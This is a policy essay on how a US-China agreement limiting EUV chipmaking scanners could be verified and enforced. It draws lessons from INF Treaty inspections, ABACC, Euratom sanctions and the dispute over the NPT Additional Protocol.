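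Neither team could enter the factory. Inspectors patrolled the fence, watched every exit, and measured vehicles or cargo above a certain size. At Magna the Soviet team used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check for anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of a Pershing II's first stage. At Votkinsk the Americans could also X-ray railcars with a machine called CargoScan, which measured a missile's second stage inside its canister. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the banned missile and 3.07 metres on the permitted one, which is how inspectors could tell them apart. Eight times a year the inspectors could have a canister opened to look inside.

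The two teams kept a common record. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes monthly reports with two originals, one for each government. Washington and Moscow could then draw their own conclusions from the same measurements.

### The railcar that waited nine days

The treaty gave the Americans the right to use CargoScan, but the Soviet side had to approve the technical documents, finish the buildings and accept the operating procedures. In January 1990, more than a year and a half after the treaty took effect, American experts declared the machine ready. Soviet officials disagreed and raised questions about X-ray safety, joint operation and the storage of the magnetic tapes.

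On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The American commander asked to scan it, and the Soviet officials refused. Both sides agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it while the two governments talked. The Federation of American Scientists records that on 9 March the Soviet officials announced they would take the railcar away. The commander protested and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more railcars left that day after only manual inspection.

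The US secretary of state, James Baker, complained to his Soviet counterpart, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days, the experts agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scan. CargoScan was working by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, calls the episode "a rare low point" in carrying out the treaty.

The two sides settled the dispute without a neutral official. The inspectors had another way to check the first missile, a diplomatic channel was open, and both governments had good reason to avoid a failure because they were negotiating the larger START treaty. A scanner agreement should deliberately include a similar backup check. If the two sides disagree about whether a counter works, inspectors should already have the right to examine a sample of wafers instead.

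The gate posts also stayed open after the Soviet Union collapsed. They closed on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), at the end of the 13 years.

### A post at the gate of a fab

A similar post would work well for EUV scanners, because they are too large to slip past an inspector. Inspectors there would have to check what went in as well as what came out, since the main worry is an undeclared machine arriving. The post would be less useful for detecting upgrades, because the parts might arrive in an ordinary crate.

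Chips are much harder to monitor from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty to limit AI training, cites the INF posts as a precedent for monitoring chip plants. But it acknowledges that a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do. A size limit like the one at Magna would be useless for wafers.

Inspectors could open boxes at random, as the Americans opened canisters. Suppose the imaginary fab from the first section sends out 40,000 wafers of car chips a month and 5,000 secret wafers of AI chips. At 25 wafers to a box, that is 1,800 boxes, of which 200 are illegal. If inspectors opened eight boxes a year, their chance of finding at least one illegal box would be

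1 − (8/9)⁸ = 61 per cent.

Opening fifty boxes would raise the chance above 99 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise an AI chip and that nobody takes the illegal boxes out in a private car. Each opened box would also reveal a customer's design to a rival.

Packaging plants may be a better place for such a post. The draft treaty points out that AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amount of fast memory, and packaging plants join that memory to the processor. An inspector there could learn how many AI chips a country was finishing without seeing how the fab printed them.

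INF-style posts would be practical at only a few sites. If the United States had 30 sites with scanners and China had 90, as in the earlier invented example, 30-person posts at every site would put 900 Chinese inspectors in America and 2,700 Americans in China. Counterintelligence officers in both countries would object to that many foreign inspectors well before budget offices objected to the cost.

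### Inspectorates that others have proposed for AI

The closest proposal to inspection by national teams is in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). It suggests putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, not just at the gate. They could read internal messages, code and computing logs, question staff and examine hardware, but could not change anything. The article argues that this would expose few additional secrets, because foreign spies can already steal most of what AI companies know.

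That argument is weaker for fabs. China still cannot print chips with EUV, even with the help of former ASML engineers, so much of the valuable knowledge has evidently been hard to steal. Letting inspectors inside would therefore reveal more at a fab than it might at an AI company. For chips, the article proposes a more modest plan in which auditors would compare the main suppliers' production and sales records with the computing power that each side declares.

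The draft treaty combines a joint body with national inspection. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body with its own director-general and a division for tracking chips and monitoring their manufacture. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own checks. This suits two powers that do not trust each other, since both would see the evidence and neither would have to accept the other's conclusions.

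*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. The agency would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes and eventually test inspections of data centres. A linked agreement would let countries import the best chips only if they met the agency's standards. The agreement gives importing countries a reason to join, but it builds on the American-led export controls that China is trying to escape.

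Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a new international organisation, because they think inspections between two countries will not be enough for a technology used worldwide. They warn that the organisation may struggle to hire. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Their most useful idea for scanners is to have unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. For example, a scanner that stopped sending data for two days could prompt a visit without a vote.

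### One contested request

Automatic triggers work only for machines the agreement already covers. Suppose American satellites photograph a convoy delivering large crates to an unlisted building in China. Washington suspects a hidden EUV scanner and asks to inspect. Beijing says the building is a military laboratory with no scanner in it, and that the Americans simply want to see the laboratory. The joint council has equal votes and splits evenly, so whether the inspection goes ahead depends on a rule the two sides chose years earlier.

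| Rule | Result of a tied vote | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection needs consensus | No inspection | The accused can always block it |
| Inspection goes ahead unless both sides vote to stop it | Inspection | Either side can go fishing for secrets |
| Each side has a yearly quota and needs no vote | Inspection, with one fewer left | The quota may run out |
| A neutral chair breaks the tie | Depends on the chair | The two sides may never agree on a chair |

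The draft treaty uses the first rule. Once the council calls a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But the council can act only by consensus, and it would have only two members, so the accused country could block the inspection. Both countries would also have to approve the inspection team.

A quota of visits looks better because it discourages visits made out of curiosity, each of which uses up one that might be needed later. China could try to waste the American quota by sending convoys of empty crates to ordinary warehouses, so the agreement might restore a visit to the quota if the host had clearly staged the evidence.

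With a quota of six visits, the Americans would use one by naming the building and stating their suspicion. The joint office would check only that the request was complete. Chinese staff could then cover their equipment and lock away their papers, because the inspectors would only need to establish whether the building contained a 180-tonne machine or the foundations and power supply for one. They could do this without reading any screens. Finding out which chips a fab had printed last month would be far more intrusive, which is another reason to limit the number of scanners before limiting their output.

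China might still refuse an inspection. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear Dispute* (2018) reports that in December 2018 Russia said it would not let the United States inspect the 9M729, the missile that Washington believed broke the INF Treaty. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. The two governments had earlier settled the CargoScan dispute, under the same treaty, within a month. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that success in such disputes often depends more on politics than on technical questions, and above all on whether both sides still want the agreement.

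The choice of rule would still determine whether a refusal broke the agreement. Under a consensus rule, China could legally block the visit, and the Americans' only evidence would be a photograph of some crates. Under a quota, keeping the inspectors out would be a violation regardless of what was in the building.

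## What happens when an inspection finds a violation?

If inspectors caught the United States or China breaking a scanner agreement, nobody could fine the offender or order it to stop. The main penalty would be the other side's response. Argentina and Brazil are in much the same position, because ABACC can report a breach but cannot punish one. Euratom can impose penalties, but only on companies, and it relies on governments to help enforce them.

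### From a discrepancy to a breach

Suppose Argentine inspectors find that a Brazilian plant's records do not match its uranium. Under the 1991 agreement that created ABACC (FUNAG, 1991), ABACC's Secretariat must immediately tell the four-member Commission. The Commission then informs Brazil, which has to correct the problem. If the cause was a clerical error, the matter would probably end there. If Brazil has broken its commitments, the Commission must inform both governments.

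The agreement contains no voting rule for the Commission, which writes its own procedures. The Commission has two members from each country, so it might split over whether a breach had occurred. Argentina would probably still know the facts, because its nationals carried out the inspection and hold half the senior posts in the Secretariat.

After that, the governments settle any dispute about the agreement through diplomacy, with no court or arbitrator. If one country commits a "serious" breach, the other may end the agreement or suspend all or part of it, and must notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The agreement does not define "serious", so the injured country would have to judge for itself. Either country can also leave on six months' notice without alleging a breach.

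Neither country seems to have used the breach clause. If Brazil broke the agreement and Argentina ended it in response, Argentina would lose its inspectors' access to Brazil just when it had most reason to want it. Suspending part of the agreement would therefore be more useful. Argentina could, for example, close one of its own plants to Brazilian inspectors while the rest of the system continued.

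### Euratom's four sanctions

Euratom's inspectors report violations to the European Commission. If a government is at fault, the Commission can set it a deadline to correct the violation. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission can take it directly to the EU's Court of Justice, skipping the preliminary stage that EU law normally requires.

Against a company, Article 83 of the Euratom treaty allows four sanctions, in order of severity:

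1. a warning;
2. the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help;
3. up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the national government choose together;
4. the loss of some or all of its nuclear material.

A company can challenge any of these in court, and its appeal suspends the sanction unless the judges order immediate enforcement.

Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, lists eight sanction decisions by the European Commission between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, and one put a company under administration. The Commission has apparently never taken away a company's material. It has a strong legal basis for doing so, because the EU nominally owns all the fissile material in its members' civil industries. The US and China would not jointly own any scanners, so a similar penalty would mean one of them giving up its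 own property.

### The uranium that went out with the empties

The European Commission put Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany, under administration. The *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how the company lost track of three boxes of enriched uranium.

On 8 May 1990, workers at Lingen took one box from a loaded pallet, then left the pallet outside near some empty containers and forgot about it. Three days later another employee loaded it onto an ordinary lorry with a shipment of empties. He noticed the radioactivity labels, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels marked "empty". The pallet flew from Luxembourg to Seattle and reached ANF's American parent company on 15 May, where a routine radiation check detected the uranium. ANF told the Commission the next day.

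The boxes held almost 150 kilograms of material, including roughly five kilograms of uranium-235, far less than the 75 kilograms that the IAEA aims to detect in uranium of this kind. The seals were intact, and the Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert anything. But it considered the negligence too serious for a warning and imposed the full four months of administration. The administrators could see every document and instruct any employee, but only on safeguards.

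ANF appealed in October. The Commission asked for immediate enforcement, and the judges granted it on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end. According to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), ANF argued that it had already tightened its procedures and that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors, but it did not object to the administrators finishing their work. The judges were struck that ANF had learned of the loss from someone else.

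The case went smoothly because the company admitted the facts and the West German government had no reason to protect it. A similar penalty might suit a careless chipmaker if its own government appointed the administrator, but the penalty would be useless if that government had ordered the violation.

### No court above both powers

The United States and China have no common court like the one that backs Euratom's sanctions. The International Court of Justice can hear cases only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and neither accepts it in general. Each could veto action against itself in the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA can refer nuclear cases. Both have also rejected international rulings against them, the United States over Nicaragua in 1986 and China over the South China Sea in 2016.

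A scanner agreement could still name an arbitrator to establish the facts, which might help persuade other countries. But if the losing side ignored the ruling, the winner would again have to choose its own response.

### Six years of argument over one missile

Disputes over suspected violations can move slowly, as the one over Russia's 9M729 missile did. The United States first raised the missile privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014. Within days, Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty with its Mk-41 missile launcher, according to a timeline by NTI (2019).

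The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2016) notes that the first public American finding of a Russian violation did not describe the missile or give any evidence. In private, the United States gave Russia the dates and coordinates of test flights and raised the matter more than thirty times, according to an article in The Moscow Times that sets out the American case. Russia denied everything. Washington released the missile's Russian name only in late 2017 and further details only in late 2018, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service report. By late 2018, Russia had deployed several battalions with the missile.

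The INF Treaty had a body for disputes over violations, the Special Verification Commission, which either side could call into session. *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (Reif, 2016) reports that it had not met since 2003. When it met again in November 2016, both sides repeated their complaints and made no progress. The Americans could not demand to see the disputed missile, because the treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, although its ban on missiles remained in force.

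In December 2017 the United States began research on a medium-range missile of its own. This was a measured response, since the treaty allowed research without flight tests and Washington could have stopped at any time. It did not change Russia's position. In October 2018 President Trump announced that he planned to withdraw from the treaty. That December the State Department gave Russia 60 days to return to "full & verifiable compliance" (quoted in Conservative Daily News, 2018). Talks in Geneva failed in January 2019. The United States gave six months' notice on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

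Better procedures might not have saved the INF Treaty. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*, Vladimir Putin complained in October 2016 that almost all of Russia's neighbours had missiles of the banned range, while none of America's neighbours made them. He added that Russia should honour the treaty anyway, but he clearly thought it was a bad deal. China might come to see a scanner agreement the same way if the agreement preserved a large American lead.

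Even so, if the right to inspect had continued, Russia would have had to show the missile or openly refuse in 2014, before it had deployed any battalions. A scanner agreement should therefore keep its inspection rights for as long as its limits last.

### Following up a suspected violation

At the imaginary fab in the first section, an inspector found 250,000 scanner passes a month that nobody could explain. They could have come from unreported car chips or from 5,000 wafers of AI chips. The table, extrapolated from the cases above, shows how an agreement might handle the question. The deadlines are invented.

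| Step | Deadline, counted from the finding | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Day 14 | The fab's government explains the passes and supplies orders and delivery records |
| Special visit | Day 21 | Inspectors examine wafers and masks that they choose at random |
| Correction | Day 51 | The fab stops the illegal work and surrenders the wafers |
| Partial suspension | From day 52 | The other side withholds an agreed benefit until the correction is complete |
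| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Inspections continue until the last day |

Most cases should end with clarification. For example, a manager who had forgotten to report 8,300 wafers of car chips could show who bought them. Since records can be forged, inspectors might also check a few against the customers' own records.

The special visit would work better than it might seem, because wafers take a long time to make. If each spends three months in the fab, 15,000 illegal wafers would be on the production line at any moment. The fab could remove them in 600 ordinary boxes before the inspectors arrived, but it would lose three months' work unless another fab could finish them.

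What counts as a correction depends on who was responsible. A careless company could accept an administrator, as ANF did. If the government had ordered the violation, the rival would want a correction it could see for itself, such as the destruction of the wafers and an equal cut in the fab's future output. The agreement should probably also set lighter penalties for companies that report their own mistakes. ANF reported its mistake within a day of learning of the uranium and still received the second-heaviest penalty, which might encourage the next company to keep quiet.

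Partial suspension is harder to make fair. If the agreement guaranteed spare parts and servicing for China's DUV scanners, Washington could withhold them until China complied. China has no similar leverage over American scanners, so it would more likely respond to an American violation by exceeding its own limit. If the United States made 20,000 wafers in violation of the agreement, China would be entitled to make 20,000 extra. This would be fair, but it would double the output the agreement was meant to prevent.

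Neither side should suspend the counters or the visits, because it could not then tell whether the other had corrected the violation. The agreement should give each complaint its own deadlines. Otherwise an accused government could respond with its own complaint, as Russia did over the Mk-41 launchers, and refuse to discuss one without the other.

### Would the response come in time?

What happens after an inspection finds a violation depends on how long fabs need to make chips from it. We roughly assume that a wafer takes three months to pass through a fab, and that a new EUV scanner takes six months to install and get working properly.

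If a fab secretly switched its existing scanners to AI chips and inspectors read the counters every month, the first suspicious reading would come after about 30 days. The special visit would follow by day 51, while the first illegal wafers were still on the production line. If inspectors read the counters only every six months, the fab would already have finished 15,000 wafers, or 450,000 chips.

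Inspectors would have more time with a new scanner, because about nine months would pass between its delivery and its first finished chips. An inspector who found the machine during installation could complete every step up to partial suspension before it produced anything. But with 12 visits a year to 30 sites, the chance of an inspector visiting a given declared site within those nine months is only about 30 per cent. At a hidden site, the response would depend entirely on whether the other government's intelligence service found the scanner and whether it was willing to show its evidence.

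A delay after a violation is detected could do more damage than detecting it late. If the dispute over the hypothetical fab lasted about six years, as the one over the 9M729 missile did, the fab could make 10.8 million chips in that time. That is more than half the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide, although the fab's chips would be less powerful.

The two countries would also need different amounts of warning. If the United States discovered a Chinese violation, American firms could order more wafers from fabs that already have EUV scanners and receive the chips in a few months. China has no working EUV fleet, so it might need years to match an American breach. It would therefore have good reason to demand more frequent checks on American fabs than it accepted on Chinese ones.

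## Would allies and other countries accept an arrangement between two powers?

America's allies could block a scanner agreement they disliked, because they make or host most of the machines. Countries without scanners could not, but they would have little reason to believe two governments that vouched for each other. Argentina and Brazil faced the same doubts in 1991, as Euratom's members had before them. Both groups responded by letting the IAEA check their inspectors' work and draw its own conclusions.

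### Who checks ABACC?

Five months after founding ABACC, Argentina and Brazil signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA. It took effect in March 1994 and covers all nuclear material in both countries. The text in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) requires the IAEA to verify ABACC's findings, partly through its own measurements, and to take "due account" of how well the Common System works.

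Marzo (2025), who helped design ABACC's inspections, stresses that the IAEA has to consider ABACC's findings. He says this requirement made the agreement easier to approve. But the IAEA does not have to agree with ABACC. If ABACC weighs 50 cylinders and reports nothing missing, the IAEA can reweigh ten of them.

The agreement limits what outsiders learn. If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, IAEA staff study the drawings on site and leave them there. The agency may not share what it learns with any other country. Argentina and Brazil can also turn down individual inspectors, though repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board.

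In return, other countries get a say if the board finds that the IAEA cannot rule out diversion to weapons, because the board can then report the matter to the UN Security Council. Five arbitrators can settle most other disputes under the agreement, but they cannot overturn that finding. Argentina would therefore not have to confront a Brazilian violation alone, whereas under the ABACC treaty it would. The four parties handle routine matters through a liaison committee, which held its 23rd meeting in 2025, according to ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23 reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025).

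### The quarrel over "self-inspection"

While governments were negotiating the NPT in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected to letting Euratom carry out the treaty's inspections in Western Europe, calling this self-inspection. All of Euratom's members belonged to NATO, so West Germany's allies would have been deciding whether West Germany was building a bomb.

Euratom's members objected to IAEA inspections too. Euratom already had its own inspectors with strong powers, and its members feared that IAEA inspectors, some from communist countries, would steal industrial secrets. They also complained that France, which did not join the NPT until 1992, would escape the new inspections.

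The NPT left room for a compromise by allowing countries to sign safeguards agreements as a group. Euratom's five founders without nuclear weapons signed the NPT but put off ratifying it until they had acceptable terms. In April 1973 they and two new members, Denmark and Ireland, reached an agreement with the IAEA, and it took effect in 1977. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA would verify their findings by making some measurements itself and by watching the inspectors work. Much of the agreement's wording was later reused in the Quadripartite Agreement.

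Having IAEA inspectors watch Euratom inspectors was a poor use of staff, but the two agencies took almost twenty years to agree to divide the work. Euratom's safeguards agreement with the IAEA also affected Japan, which would not ratify the NPT until it was sure of equally good terms. If the United States and China negotiated special terms for their own fabs, South Korea or Japan might reasonably ask for the same.

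### Why Brazil and Argentina refuse wider inspections

The IAEA's presence has not satisfied everyone, because its rights in Argentina and Brazil mostly concern declared material. The Additional Protocol would also let IAEA inspectors visit other places. By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA, but neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed it.

The IAEA's yearly conclusion about Argentina and Brazil still covers only the nuclear material they declare. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich point out in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* that the agency therefore cannot say whether either country is fully keeping its NPT promise. Signing the Additional Protocol would not immediately bring the wider conclusion that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2024, the IAEA reached that conclusion for only 75 of the 137 states that had both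 full safeguards and the protocol.

Brazil argues that the protocol places new burdens on countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers neglect their duty to disarm. It also objects to the cost and to the effect on its nuclear industry. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, doubts that slow disarmament is the main reason. She thinks Brazil and Argentina worry more that rich countries will use non-proliferation rules to deny them technology, as the United States did in the 1970s. Brazil probably also worries that the protocol covers workshops that make centrifuges, since it went to great lengths to hide a centrifuge bearing from inspectors at Resende.

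Argentina has more to gain from signing the protocol, because it exports nuclear technology and greater foreign confidence would help it. Advisers to Mauricio Macri, who became president in 2015, favoured signing. A group of Argentine academics and security specialists replied that signing without Brazil would destroy the system the two countries had built over 25 years. La Nación's *Armas nucleares, fuente de tensión geopolítica*, an opinion article from June 2025, describes Argentina as willing to join once Brazil is ready. Loyalty to the mutual system has thus become a reason to resist wider outside inspection, and the United States and China could use the same excuse.

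### The 2011 compromise

The dispute became acute in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. From 2004 the group debated stricter conditions for selling equipment that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium from used fuel. Most members wanted to require the Additional Protocol. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2010), and the group decides by consensus.

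A draft from 2008 would have accepted a regional arrangement that achieved "the same objective" as the protocol. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, objected to this wording in *NSG Should Lead By Example on Sensitive Technology Transfers* (2011), published just before the final negotiations. He argued that ABACC could not achieve that objective because it did not give the IAEA the access needed to look for secret plants. He also warned against making another special case, three years after the group had exempted India from its normal rules.

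In June 2011 the 46 members agreed that a buyer must have the protocol or, "pending this", appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which could include a regional system. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) welcomed the decision. Brazil's foreign ministry said the group now recognised ABACC as an alternative to the protocol, but the group's chairman said the protocol was the norm.

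Jonas and colleagues defend the compromise on narrower grounds than Brazil does. They think the suppliers accepted that mutual inspection gives more assurance than ordinary IAEA safeguards but less than the protocol. They give weight to ABACC's long record without problems and doubt that suppliers would trust a new regional system as much. One of the three, John Carlson, had earlier written that refusing the protocol "erodes confidence" in a country's intentions, so the compromise's defenders and critics disagree less than they appear to.

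ABACC can assure Argentina that Brazil is not misusing Resende, but the critics are right that ABACC's routine inspections cannot assure Japan or Canada that no secret plant exists. Kassenova suggests that ABACC itself could be given authority to look for undeclared material and activities.

### The dispute in 2026

Neither side has changed its position much. At the NPT review conference in May, Brazil (2026) said that the protocol was voluntary and could not be a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. Argentina (2026) asked the conference to add "voluntary" to its draft text and to stop urging countries to sign "as soon as possible". In another statement, Argentina called ABACC's system more demanding than the NPT requires. That is true of the inspections at declared plants, but it does not answer the critics' objection.

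The European Union called such protocols "indispensable" in a statement to the IAEA's board (EEAS, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*). The review conference could not settle the matter because it ended without an agreed text (L'Orient Today, *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*). The United States and Argentina are negotiating a replacement for their nuclear cooperation agreement, which expires in 2027. Their joint statement in March did not mention the protocol, so the United States does not seem to be making it a public condition (Argentine Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee*, 2026).

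Brazil is also negotiating with both agencies over fuel for a planned nuclear-powered submarine. The Quadripartite Agreement allows special procedures for such fuel. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition, but it has no right to classified knowledge of how the navy uses the fuel. An agreement on scanners could treat military fabs similarly, with other countries learning how many scanners of each type the fabs contain, but not what the scanners print.

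### What would supplier and host countries want?

In lithography, the outsiders whose consent matters most make money from the machines, whereas the IAEA has a stake in ABACC but does not profit from selling centrifuges. *Brazil Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, argues that ABACC's model fits poorly where countries compete for profits instead of sharing a fear of catastrophe. Chipmaking involves both competition and fear, and the allies may feel the loss of profit more directly than the danger from AI.

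No government seems to have stated a position on scanner safeguards. The fears and gains below are inferences from each country's role in the industry.

| | Part in the industry | Likely fear | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's scanners | Lost sales, leaked designs | A neutral answer to smuggling claims |
| Japan | Nikon's scanners, chemicals, the Rapidus fab | A freeze that stops Rapidus from growing | Earlier warning of China's progress |
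| Germany | Mirrors from Zeiss, lasers from Trumpf | Inspectors at its component factories | Steadier export rules |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix | Pressure from both powers | Security for its fabs in China |
| Taiwan | TSMC, with the largest EUV fleet | Chinese inspectors, a deal made without it | A voice in rules that affect it |

The Dutch perhaps have the most to lose and the most influence. If a freeze cancelled orders for 40 EUV scanners at $180 million each, ASML would lose about $7 billion in sales and could recover only part of that by servicing older machines. Any register would be based on ASML's delivery records, which the Dutch government could refuse to share. It might cooperate if the United States stopped threatening to control ASML's business.

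Japan would probably object to a freeze for the same reason many countries resented the NPT. Rapidus has only just begun, so a limit based on present numbers would favour the companies that started earlier. Japan might ask for an allowance to grow, and China would then ask for one too.

South Korea is an American ally, but Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory fabs in China. If the agreement counted machines by territory, the scanners in these Korean-owned fabs would use up part of China's allowance, and Beijing might push the owners out to make room for Chinese firms. Seoul would also remember that China punished Korean businesses in 2017 because South Korea had accepted an American missile-defence system.

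Countries with no scanners would worry mainly about price. If the two powers agreed to make fewer AI chips, India or Brazil might have to pay more for them and could see the agreement as a cartel. They would be easier to persuade if the limits came with a guaranteed supply of chips for ordinary uses.

### Soviet inspectors on allied bases

The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve a similar problem in 1987, because many of the missiles banned by the INF Treaty were based in other countries. Three days after signing the treaty, the United States agreed with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany to let Soviet inspectors visit the American missile sites there. The Soviet Union exchanged diplomatic notes with each of the five, and made a similar agreement with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it kept its own missiles. None of these host countries joined the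 INF Treaty.

The missiles and their crews were American, so the host countries only had to let the inspectors in. The same method would suit a fab that the American government owned abroad, but there are none. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, owns its scanners, so Washington cannot promise to open the building or remove a machine.

West Germany's Pershing 1a missiles are a closer parallel. The West German air force owned 72 of them, while the United States controlled their nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union wanted the missiles included in the INF Treaty, but the United States replied that it could not bargain away an ally's weapons. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl ended the dispute by promising that West Germany would scrap the missiles once the two powers had destroyed theirs. South Korea could make a similar promise about its scanners without signing a treaty with China. But Kohl gave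 up old missiles that his country would soon have had to replace, whereas South Korea would be limiting its most important export industry.

### Taiwan cannot simply sign

Taiwan is harder, because Beijing claims the island and opposes any treaty that treats it as a state. The United States has not formally recognised Taiwan's government since 1979. Even visas for Chinese inspectors would be contentious. Beijing would seem to be acknowledging a border if its inspectors accepted them, but Taiwan would seem to be giving up that border if it let the inspectors in without them.

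Taiwan also has the strongest reason to fear what inspectors might learn. China has not ruled out taking the island by force, and a plan of a fab's power and water supplies would help an attacker. Many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on TSMC helps protect them, so they might see even a harmless cap on production as a threat to their security.

The IAEA has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants since December 1971, when its board stopped recognising Taiwan's government as China's representative. The inspections take place under an agreement to which the United States is also a party, and the agency's reports call the island "Taiwan, China". Beijing, which joined the agency in 1984, tolerates the inspections, presumably because it does not want Taiwan to have a nuclear weapon.

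A scanner agreement could copy the arrangement. An outside body would inspect TSMC under a contract backed by Washington, with no Chinese or American inspectors. Both powers would receive a count of scanners but no floor plans. Beijing would have a reason to tolerate this because it would otherwise know nothing about the largest EUV fleet in the world. Taiwan's government would still have to agree, and it would probably want an American assurance that the deal did not weaken other US support.

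### Giving outsiders a part

The table compares four ways to involve other countries. They can be combined, and the judgements are again inferences.

| Remedy | What outsiders would get | What they would lack | Who might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer seats | Early knowledge of plans and disputes | A vote | China, if every observer is an American ally |
| Shared findings | A yearly statement of results | The evidence behind it | Chipmakers, if it reveals output |
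| Outside auditor | An independent check on both powers | Control over what happens next | Both powers, over access to military fabs |
| Full membership | A vote, with duties to match | Little | China, which could be outnumbered |

Sharing findings with other countries is the easiest remedy but offers them the least reassurance. If both powers wanted to exceed their limits by 5 per cent, each could overlook the other's excess, and they could jointly report that both had complied.

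Even an outside auditor with a small staff would make that kind of collusion risky. Take the earlier invented example of 30 American and 90 Chinese sites, and suppose the two governments have secretly agreed to ignore violations at 12 of them. If the auditor picks 20 of the 120 sites at random, it has about a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 12. With violations at only three sites, the chance falls to 42 per cent. These figures assume that the auditor recognises any violation at the sites it visits, and they do not cover secret fabs.

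The auditor would need rules like those in the Quadripartite Agreement. It could study sensitive drawings on site, take nothing away and publish only its conclusion. A neutral auditor would be hard to find. The IAEA has the experience but no mandate for chips, and most EUV engineers come from US allies. Auditors from other countries could at least count machines.

Full membership makes most sense for the Netherlands and Japan, because the register depends on information from their manufacturers. China would be outvoted on almost everything if each member had an equal vote. The supplier countries could instead vote only on matters that affected their own companies or territory, such as delivery records and visits to their factories. Only the United States and China would make decisions about an alleged violation by either of them.

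### The case for a narrow deal

Getting everyone's consent could take years. A deal covering only machines on American and Chinese soil would need two signatures and would avoid the question of Taiwan. Argentina and Brazil also started with an agreement between two countries. ABACC was inspecting plants in 1992, about two years before the Quadripartite Agreement took effect, and its early work gave the IAEA a working system to check.

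Even if a narrow deal did not satisfy other countries, it could give both governments a tested way to count scanners and to settle an accusation before it became a crisis. The allies would benefit from calmer US–China relations, much as Western Europe benefited from a missile treaty it had not signed. They might also find it easier to join a system once they could see what it required of them.

The case for an agreement between only two countries is much stronger for a register of machines than for a cap. A register covering the two countries would be incomplete but accurate. A cap covering only those countries would push orders to fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, so China would have accepted a real limit in exchange for a nominal one on the United States. A two-country deal could also become a reason to refuse wider inspections, as ABACC's did. The two powers could reduce that risk by setting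 a date in the first agreement for talks with the supplier countries, and by making any later cap depend on the result of those talks.

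## What first steps are open to the United States and China?

The United States and China could begin with steps that need no treaty, such as agreeing on definitions and letting a few engineers tour an old fab. Their leaders discussed AI several times in 2026, but no public account of those talks seems to mention verification. American negotiators also kept export controls on chipmaking equipment off the agenda.

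### What the leaders agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year. At the first summit, in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials liked the idea because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could take that motive as a reason to say little in the talks.

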